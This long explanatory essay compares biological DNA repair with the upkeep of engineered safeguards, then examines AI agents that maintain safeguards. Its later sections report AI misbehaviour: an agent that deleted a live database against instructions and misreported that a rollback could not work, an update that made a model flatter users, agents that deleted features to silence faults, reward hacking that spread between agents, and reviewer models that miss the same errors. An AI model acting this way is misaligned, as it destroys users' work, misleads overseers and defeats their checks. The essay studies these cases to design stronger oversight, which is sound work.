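When damage affects only one strand of DNA, excision repair cuts out the damaged stretch and fills the gap by copying the other strand. When both strands break at the same place, neither can serve as the template. *Sending out an SOS* (Lima-Noronha, Fonseca and colleagues, 2022) describes how bacteria then use homologous recombination, which copies the missing sequence from a second, intact copy of the DNA, such as the one a cell has just made before dividing. Both methods are normally accurate.

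End joining needs no template. Proteins attach the broken ends directly to each other, often after trimming or filling them, so the sequence may lose or gain letters. This repair is usually better than leaving the break open, which can kill the cell or make it lose a large piece of a chromosome.

A damaged letter can also stop a polymerase in the middle of copying. Translesion polymerases fit DNA more loosely, so they can copy past the damage, but they cannot proofread and often insert a wrong letter. Lima-Noronha and colleagues put the error rate of one of them, DinB, at between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 letters on undamaged DNA. *E. coli* as a whole makes about one error in four billion letters, but that figure includes every layer of correction, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between the enzymes. DinB is quite accurate when it copies past certain kinds of damage.

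### The SOS response

*E. coli* normally keeps its most error-prone polymerase, Pol V, switched off. It makes Pol V as part of the SOS response, a set of about 40 genes that become active when damage exposes single strands of DNA. A protein called LexA blocks these genes until another protein, RecA, binds to the exposed strands and causes LexA to cut itself in two. *After 30 Years of Study, the Bacterial SOS Response Still Surprises Us* describes what follows:

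1. Within minutes, LexA falls nearly tenfold and the cell makes more of the proteins for excision repair.
2. Production of RecA and other recombination proteins rises more slowly. Another protein stops the cell from dividing, which gives it time to finish the repairs.
3. If damage remains after about 40 minutes, the cell makes Pol V.

Once the exposed strands are gone, LexA builds up again and switches the response off.

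Pol V is likely to introduce errors, but it lets a cell survive damage that would otherwise almost certainly kill it. Suppose a cell has 20 damaged sites that block copying, and copying past each one carries a 5% risk of a fatal mutation. The cell has a 36% chance of surviving if Pol V copies past them all, and no chance if copying stays blocked. If excision repair first removes 18 of the sites, the chance rises to 90%, so it helps to use the accurate methods first.

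Cells don't follow this order strictly. *E. coli* makes two other translesion polymerases early in the response, and Lima-Noronha and colleagues mention recent evidence that it may use such enzymes before some of the accurate methods.

Biologists also disagree about whether the extra mutations are a side effect or the reason these polymerases evolved, since a few mutations might help bacteria adapt to stress. *The SOS response increases bacterial fitness, but not evolvability* (2015) found that the response helped bacteria cope with a low dose of antibiotic but did not make them better at evolving. This favours the side-effect explanation, at least at that dose. If the mutations were the purpose, the SOS response would be a poor model for a safeguard, because a safeguard gains nothing from random changes.

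### Why evolution leaves some repair inaccurate

Natural selection favours genes that make DNA copying more accurate, because their carriers have fewer harmful mutations. But each improvement matters less as errors become rarer, and chance also affects which genes spread, especially in small populations. Biologists call this effect random genetic drift. In *Evolution of the mutation rate* (2010), Michael Lynch argued that accuracy stops improving once drift outweighs the benefit of any further improvement, a limit known as the drift barrier.

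Suppose a new gene prevents ΔU harmful mutations per generation, and each would have reduced its carrier's reproduction by a fraction s. In a sexual population, a gene stays together with the mutations it causes for only about two generations on average, so its advantage is at most about 2sΔU. Selection can reliably favour the gene only if

2sΔU > 1/(2Nₑ)

where Nₑ is the effective population size, a measure of how weak drift is. If s is 0.001 and Nₑ is 100,000, the gene must prevent more than one harmful mutation per 400 offspring. If Nₑ is 100 million, one per 400,000 is enough.

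*A narrow range of transcript-error rates across the Tree of Life* reports that mutation rates per letter of DNA vary about a thousandfold between species and tend to be lower in species with larger populations, which broadly fits the theory. Lynch estimated population sizes by dividing a species' genetic variation by its mutation rate, so errors in the mutation rates could create part of this pattern, though probably not all of it. A 2026 review, *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, questions whether the theory explains differences among mammals, whose population sizes vary much less.

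The main alternative explanation is that greater accuracy would take cells too much time or energy. But in a 2022 experiment reported in *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, bacteria without mismatch repair quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other means, so they evidently had room to improve.

The drift barrier can also explain why seldom-used polymerases stay error-prone. Suppose a backup polymerase is used in one of every 1,000 cell divisions, copies 100 DNA letters each time, and gets one letter in 10,000 wrong. It would cause an average of one mutation per 100,000 divisions. *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing* puts the total for microbes at roughly one mutation per 300 copies of the genome. A perfect backup would therefore prevent only about 0.3% of mutations, so selection for greater accuracy would be very weak.

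Lynch found a similar contrast within *E. coli*. To build proteins, the bacterium makes short-lived RNA copies of its genes, and it gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, nearly 40,000 times its error rate for DNA. A faulty RNA copy soon disappears, but the cell's descendants inherit a DNA mutation.

### Do rarely used backups in engineering decay too?

Software engineers have noticed something similar. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, from Amazon Web Services, warns that fallback code, which runs only when the normal method fails, may not run for years. If it contains a bug, the engineers who wrote it will probably have forgotten how it works by the time the bug appears.

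Backup polymerases and emergency pumps are both used rarely, so few of their errors get corrected. But a backup polymerase stays inaccurate because its errors barely affect the average cell. An emergency pump may exist solely for one occasion in thirty years, so its owner has a strong reason to make it reliable, however seldom it runs. The owner can also test the pump between emergencies, which evolution can't do with a polymerase.

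Adding a backup can also weaken what it protects. In *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution*, Frank (2007) used a mathematical model to show that when one trait protects an organism from another trait's failures, selection often favours a version of the protected trait that uses fewer resources but works less well. Removing the protection later would expose the weaker trait.

In *Robustness and complexity* (2023), Frank admits that convincing cases in nature are hard to find, and his best example is computer storage. Once engineers began spreading data over several disks, so that one could fail without losing any data, they could buy cheaper disks that failed more often.

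That can be a sensible saving, but it uses up some of the safety that redundancy provides. If two independent disks each have a 1% chance of failing before anyone can replace them, the chance of losing both is 0.01%. If each disk instead has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of losing both is 1%, the same as the chance of losing a single disk of the better kind.

### Eigen's error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a genetic sequence can be before copying errors destroy the information in it. In the simplest version, one original sequence reproduces σ times as fast as any mutant. If each of its N letters has a chance u of miscopying, a fraction (1 − u)^N of its copies are perfect. The original persists only if σ(1 − u)^N is greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives the greatest length, for small u:

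N ≈ ln(σ)/u

With an error rate of 1% and σ of about 2.7, the limit is about 100 letters. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* notes that 100 letters could encode a protein of only 33 amino acids. Early life therefore faced a circular problem, because accurate copying needs complex proteins, but a genome long enough to encode them needs accurate copying. *Hypercycle* calls this Eigen's paradox.

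Making the original reproduce faster raises the limit surprisingly little. Raising σ to 10 increases the limit only to about 230 letters, whereas halving the error rate doubles it. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* gives a fuller formula, in which the limit also doubles if half of all mutations are harmless.

*Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* explains that whether the threshold exists, and where, depends on how mutations affect reproduction. Most studies unrealistically assume that one sequence reproduces well and all its mutants reproduce equally poorly.

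The formula also relies on competition, since the original survives by outbreeding its faulty copies. A single chain of copies has no such protection. At the microbial rate of about 0.003 mutations per copy, which is far below Eigen's threshold, it has only about a 5% chance of being unchanged after 1,000 copies. Someone maintaining one safeguard therefore can't assume that an error rate is safe just because it is below a threshold.

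### How bowhead whales live for two centuries

Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years and weigh over 80 tonnes. They apparently do not develop cancer often, even though having so many cells for so long might be expected to make it common. Elephants, which also have little cancer, have extra copies of a gene that helps kill damaged cells. In *Evidence for improved DNA repair in long-lived bowhead whale* (*Nature*, 2025), Firsanov, Zacher and colleagues tested whether the whales have extra defences of this kind.

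Researchers introduced changes known to cause cancer into human and whale fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell. Human cells became cancerous after five changes, but whale cells needed only four. Whale cells were also no more likely than human cells to die after DNA damage, but they accumulated fewer mutations, both in tumours and after exposure to several damaging chemicals.

The researchers then cut the same gene in whale, human, cow and mouse cells and read its sequence after repair. Most copies of the gene in the human, cow and mouse cells had lost DNA letters, while whale cells had the largest share of unaltered copies. The cutting tool worked about equally well in all four species, so the difference probably isn't due to more whale genes escaping the cut. The test may exaggerate how often repair goes wrong, because the tool can cut an accurately repaired gene again.

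A protein called CIRBP seems to explain part of the difference. Whale cells contain much more of it than human cells do. Adding the whale version to human cells improved both end joining and homologous recombination, and reducing CIRBP in whale cells made both less efficient. Fruit flies that produced extra CIRBP had a death rate about a quarter lower than other flies. The human version worked at least as well in flies as the whale version, so the amount of the protein may matter more than its exact form.

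None of this proves that accurate repair is why the whales live so long. Most human cancers begin in other types of cell, the study used only a few animals per species, and nobody has tested extra CIRBP in a whole mammal. Paniagua and Joyce (2026) suggest in *Insights into a long life without cancer* that the high CIRBP levels may be an adaptation to cold water.

*Molecular evolution of animal aging* describes broader evidence from a comparison of 20 rodent species with maximum lifespans from 3 to over 40 years. Longer-lived species repaired double-strand breaks more efficiently, but their excision repair was no better. Two lead authors from the whale study wrote this account, so it is not an independent assessment.

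A rough calculation shows how better repair could compensate for a cell needing fewer changes to become cancerous. Suppose a cell has a one-in-1,000 chance of acquiring each cancer-causing change, independently of the others. If it needs four changes instead of five, its risk is 1,000 times higher. Making each change 5.6 times less likely would offset this, because 5.6 multiplied by itself across the four changes is about 1,000. In a whale with 1,000 times as many cells as a person, each change would have to be about 32 times less likely to keep the whole animal's risk equal to the person's.

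### How far the comparison with safeguards goes

Homologous recombination uses a second copy of the DNA as a template, so it works only if that copy is undamaged. For the same reason, it makes sense to finish and test work on one backup before touching the other. Layered correction is also worth imitating, if the layers are as separate as proofreading and mismatch repair, which use different proteins at different times.

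The SOS response is a good model for choosing between repairs. *UV-Induced Mutagenesis in Escherichia coli SOS Response* describes it as proportionate to the damage. Engineers can likewise start with the repair least likely to make things worse and save a dangerous one for when the system would otherwise be lost, as Voyager 1 nearly was.

The comparison fails because a failed repair has different consequences in the two cases. If heavy damage leaves each bacterium with a 1% chance of surviving, a colony of 1,000 is almost certain to have at least one survivor. The lineage continues through the cells in which repair worked, and their descendants can replace the cells that died. A civilisation that depends on one safeguard with a 1% chance of surviving a repair will probably lose it.

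Life's long history is a misleading guide to how safe repeated repair can be, because most species that ever lived are extinct and biologists can study living cells only from lineages that survived. Those lineages also didn't preserve their original sequences or purposes. A bacterium's descendants may thrive after losing a function, but a fire alarm that no longer detects fires is useless, however reliably engineers copy it.

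Test copies and independent backups give engineers a small population of versions, so they can discard one that fails. This works as long as one failure leaves the other versions, and the people who maintain them, intact. If a safeguard misses a pandemic that could destroy the whole civilisation, there may be nobody left to copy the version that worked.

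## Letting automation and AI repair and update safeguards

Much software already maintains itself. Programs restart crashed servers, replace old settings and take faulty machines out of service many times an hour, and AI systems can now also write the repairs. Automation can cut the time between repairs or updates from months to minutes. More frequent maintenance makes a safeguard safer only if it leaves few latent faults, rarely causes harm directly and doesn't put the same fault in every backup.

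### How Amazon's automation erased its own addresses

On 19 October 2025, a fault in ordinary automation disrupted Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs computing services for other companies. The faulty system manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services need. Computers find these addresses by looking up DynamoDB's name in the Domain Name System (DNS). Amazon constantly updates the DNS entries as it adds machines and as others fail.

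One program, the Planner, writes lists of addresses, called plans. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies run independently in separate locations, so that updates continue if one copy fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two of them interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
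2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and a second Enactor put the latest into effect.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main entry and overwrote the latest plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then, and it did not repeat it.
4. The second Enactor ran its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than its own. It deleted the plan that had just gone into use.

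The main entry was now empty, so computers could not find the database. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying a new plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They took 50 minutes to trace the problem to DNS and almost two more hours to restore the addresses.

Having three Enactors protected Amazon against a broken machine, but not against a fault in the logic they all shared. A maintenance step emptied the entry, so this was a maintenance-induced failure, even though no technician caused it.

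Other automation then prolonged the outage. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers tried to reconnect to all of them at once, and so many attempts timed out that it stopped making progress. Engineers had no established procedure for this and restarted parts of the system selectively. Later, automatic health checks began testing new machines before their network connections were ready. The checks repeatedly took working equipment out of service and put it back until engineers switched off part of the mechanism. The event lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

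AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also decided to limit how much capacity the health checks can remove at once, which should reduce the damage from a mistaken removal even if nobody foresees its cause.

### How often to intervene when intervening costs almost nothing

Automation saves labour, but testing too often can cause more harm than it prevents. In the earlier example of a safeguard needed once a century, each test had a one-in-a-million chance of directly causing harm, and the best interval was 52 days. At that interval, decay caused seven harms per million years. Testing every hour would prevent nearly all of them, but if each test carried the same risk, the tests themselves would cause almost 8,800 harms over the same period. For hourly testing to do no more direct harm than testing every 52 days, each test's chance of directly causing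 harm would have to be below one in a billion.

A test that only reads data may be that safe. A repair program that can delete things is much harder to trust so far.

The risk from repeated changes also builds up faster, because an AI system that makes ten changes a day makes 10,000 in less than three years.

### How well AI finds and fixes flaws

The largest public test of AI repair was a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours finding and fixing flaws planted in real open-source software, with no human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws and patched 43. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. DARPA then paid the finalists to examine other important software, and by March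 2026 they had found 83 real flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The teams also submitted many wrong patches. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report that the share of correct patches ranged from 23% to 100% among five of the teams. The lowest shares partly reflect the contest's rules, under which a team lost only 6% of its score on a challenge if half its submissions were wrong. The systems also needed maintenance themselves, as those in second and third place stopped working partway through and nobody was allowed to restart them.

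Patches that are wrong but pass every automatic check are more worrying. Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler AI agents (programs that use a language model to run commands and edit files) on the same flaws. The agents produced 110 patches that stopped the demonstration attack and passed the project's own tests. Human reviewers judged 46 of them (42%) to be wrong. Some prevented the crash without removing its cause, and one introduced a memory leak. Both agents used a model from early 2025, so agents with newer models may do better.

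Three other studies measured different kinds of error. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) tested 319 AI-written patches for known security flaws. *TensorBench* (2026) measured how often AI-written changes broke a test that had passed before. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes that could break other programs, such as renaming a function those programs use.

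| Reported by | What counts as an error | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A security patch passes the automatic checks, but people judge it wrong | 42% |
| Al-Maamari | A security patch fails to fix the flaw or breaks something | 75% |
| *TensorBench* | A change breaks at least one existing test | 16% to 37%, depending on the model |
| Ferdous and colleagues | A changed file could break other programs | 3.5% (7.4% for human programmers) |

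Only the last row compares AI with people, and it seems to favour AI. But the human programmers changed about 36 source files per submission and the AI agents about five, so the two groups were probably doing different work. Keeping an existing safeguard running also involves a lot of maintenance, where the comparison favours people. When reorganising code without changing what it does, agents made potentially breaking changes in 6.7% of files and people in 4.4%. For routine chores, the figures were 9.4% and 5.0%.

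An AI agent can also remove a fault by deleting the feature that contains it. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), one model working alone did so in 31 of 125 attempts. Deleting an alarm stops its false alarms, so a manager who counts only complaints would think the repair had worked.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) argues that a fix that blocks the demonstration attack but breaks part of the feature is worse than no fix, because it gives false assurance. This claim is too strong if attackers are already using the demonstrated method, which the fix would block. It is more convincing for a safeguard that sits idle, because the false assurance can last for years.

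### Finding the faults that a repair leaves behind

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) studied what happens when nobody checks an agent's work before giving it another request. They built 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 open-source projects. The agent started each request in a fresh conversation, working on the code left from the previous request. Hidden tests graded every step, but the agent never saw the results.

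Ten agents completed 95% of requests on average when they received them one at a time, but only 51% of chains of requests ended with every test passing. Much of this drop occurs because the risk of failure accumulates over a chain. At 95% per request, about 36% of chains would have no failure at any step, close to the 39% that Cuadron and Gupta observed. The share that ended with every test passing was higher because agents later repaired some of the damage.

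There is better evidence that unnoticed mistakes make later work worse. Agents failed about twice as often on requests that started from broken code as on requests that started from working code. Some of the requests that started from broken code were simply harder, but agents failed the same requests 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they began from the human developers' code.

An automated maintainer could make up for frequent errors by finding them quickly, but only if it can detect them. In the earlier example, the one latent fault in 100 that escaped every test accounted for about nine-tenths of the risk. A machine that found all the other faults within an hour instead of five weeks would reduce the risk by only 9%. If it also made three times as many errors, the risk would be 2.7 times as high as before.

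Studies disagree about how well AI reviewers find errors:

- Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs. The models judged 53% of them correctly, barely better than tossing a coin.
- Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, let three models run their own tests on 90 patches. Every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, even at the highest effort setting they tried.
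- In *Broken by Default* (2026), models recognised 70 of 89 security flaws (79%) in code they had written themselves.

The last result is less encouraging than it looks, because all 89 programs contained a flaw. A model that called every program unsafe would have scored 100%. But Shen and colleagues may have underrated their reviewers, because for 32 of the 55 patches they counted as wrong, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour the patch lacked.

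AI agents do much better at repairs when something else finds the error. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, giving one model the findings from an outside check raised its repair rate from 45% to 93%. Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and let them try one repair, which raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. But these repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked.

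### AI agents that damaged live systems

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing, but the instruction did not remove its ability to alter the database. The agent also wrongly reported that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating live databases from those used for development.

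Amazon disputes a similar story about its coding agent, Kiro. In December 2025, a tool that AWS customers use to track their spending stopped working for 13 hours in part of mainland China. Unnamed employees told the Financial Times that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026). Two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but the agent had its operator's permissions, which were broader than intended.

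Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same problem could occur with any tool or with manual work. It also said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. The Decoder repeats a Financial Times claim that a second outage involved another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon says it is entirely false that a second event affected AWS.

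The two accounts of the December outage match on the permissions, but Amazon does not say in its statement whether Kiro decided to delete anything. If Kiro did, the agent's decision caused the damage that the permissions made possible. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems, which is a sensible precaution whichever account is right.

A dispute followed in March 2026 over AI's role in outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon says that none of those incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Because a person made the change, a rule that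 covered only changes made by AI would not have applied.

These few cases cannot give a direct-harm chance per change, because nobody has published how many changes such agents make without trouble.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

An AI system's trained behaviour can also be a safeguard. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that each looked beneficial alone but together apparently weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of the changes trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

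| Check before launch | Result | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good | None specifically measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not block the launch | They mostly looked for harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | The measures included the same kind of ratings used in training |
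| Expert testers | Some said the model felt slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the trial and the automated tests |

The third row is an example of shared error. If people rate flattering answers higher, training on their ratings will make the model more flattering, and a trial that relies on the same ratings will count this as an improvement. A larger trial would have given the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence.

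OpenAI began the rollout on a Thursday and finished it the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The rollback worked because the old model was still available. A slower rollout would have protected more people, because this one reached everyone before the company understood the problem. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block a launch over testers' doubts even when the measurements look good.

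### When the writer, the reviewer and the monitor make the same mistake

Suppose an AI model writes a wrong repair 10% of the time. A second copy reviews the repair and a third monitors the result, and each misses 20% of the wrong ones. If their misses are independent, 0.4% of all repairs are wrong and unnoticed. If the monitor misses exactly what the reviewer misses, the share is 2%. If all three copies are wrong about what the safeguard is for, the share could approach 10%.

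Using a reviewer model from a different company helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time in one dataset, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies, but they also made fewer errors, so an accurate reviewer may still be the better choice.

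In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents repeat the experiment in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program. The agents used models from several companies and three programming languages, and 48 of their versions passed the entry test. In a million test cases, two or more versions failed together 429 times. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened about 115 times. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification that every agent had received.

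Redundancy still removed about two-thirds of the failures. A single version failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that voted on the answer failed 131 times on average. But if the versions had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once.

A reviewer that can edit the code adds another danger, because its edits can also leave latent faults. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) describes cases in which a reviewing model replaced correct code with code that failed hidden tests.

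Agents can also copy bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. It had to report the fault and not write code aimed at the test. Breaking this rule counted as cheating.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
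|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

In the third row, the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents still cheated, perhaps because the rejected code showed them how. A warning from an honest agent worked much better when the teammate's cheat carried no label, with 20% of agents cheating, than when it was marked as accepted, with 82% cheating.

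These results have limits. About four-fifths of the agents used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but no agent cheated on the second.

The experiments still suggest how a shared maintenance log could defeat redundancy. If an agent cheats to get one pump controller past a faulty test, and the log records the job as successful, agents working on the other controllers may do the same. The failures would then have a common cause even if each agent wrote its own code.

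### What automated maintainers do better

People make many of the same mistakes, and they also get tired and run short of time. During the patching rush of November 2026, engineers had too many updates to test each one properly. An AI system can work through such updates all night. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, a review by the most expensive model cost about nine cents, so an organisation could afford to check every change and every backup separately.

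A model's ability to do a lot of work quickly is most useful when the result does not depend on its own judgement. For example, a model can run thousands of simulated attacks against a filter and record which ones get through. Formal proofs have the same advantage, because an independent checker verifies them. False alarms from such checks need not do much harm. When Cuadron and Gupta randomly told agents that correct work was wrong, about 98% of the unnecessary repairs left it working.

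This is a good reason to let AI test safeguards and propose repairs, but a weaker reason to let the same system approve its own repairs, because the reviewing models did badly at judging whether repairs were good enough.

### What to require before a safeguard changes itself

An overseer could set these conditions:

1. Keep the final tests where the maintaining system can neither read nor edit them. Mark a repair as accepted only after it passes, since other agents may copy whatever the log approves.
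2. Test the safeguard's purpose. A filter must still block attacks and an alarm must still sound, because an agent can make error messages stop by deleting the function that produces them.
3. Give the system permission to change one backup at a time, and no permission to delete the old version or alter the others. Enforce this through access controls, because Replit's agent had an instruction and ignored it.
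4. Limit how much it can change or switch off in an hour, and make it check again, immediately before acting, that its information is current. Either rule could have reduced the damage in Amazon's outage.
5. Keep a rollback that works when the maintaining system is broken, and have people practise using it.
6. Let a tester's doubts stop a change even when every measurement looks good.
7. Require separate human approval for any change to the tests, the permissions or the statement of what the safeguard must do.

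The overseer should also measure how often the checks miss the same faults. Staff can plant 100 harmless faults and record which ones the reviewer and the monitor miss. If each misses 20 and their misses are independent, about four faults will get past both. If 15 get past both, the second check adds very little, and the overseer should replace it with a different kind of check, such as a physical measurement.

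Operators can then give the system more permission in stages. At first, the system proposes changes and people install them. If people examine 300 proposals in a row and find no fault, the rule of three puts the rate of faults they can detect below about 1%. That bound may be good enough for a filter with working backups, but it is far too weak for a safeguard whose failure would be permanent. If engineers replace the AI model that does the maintenance, the count should restart at zero.
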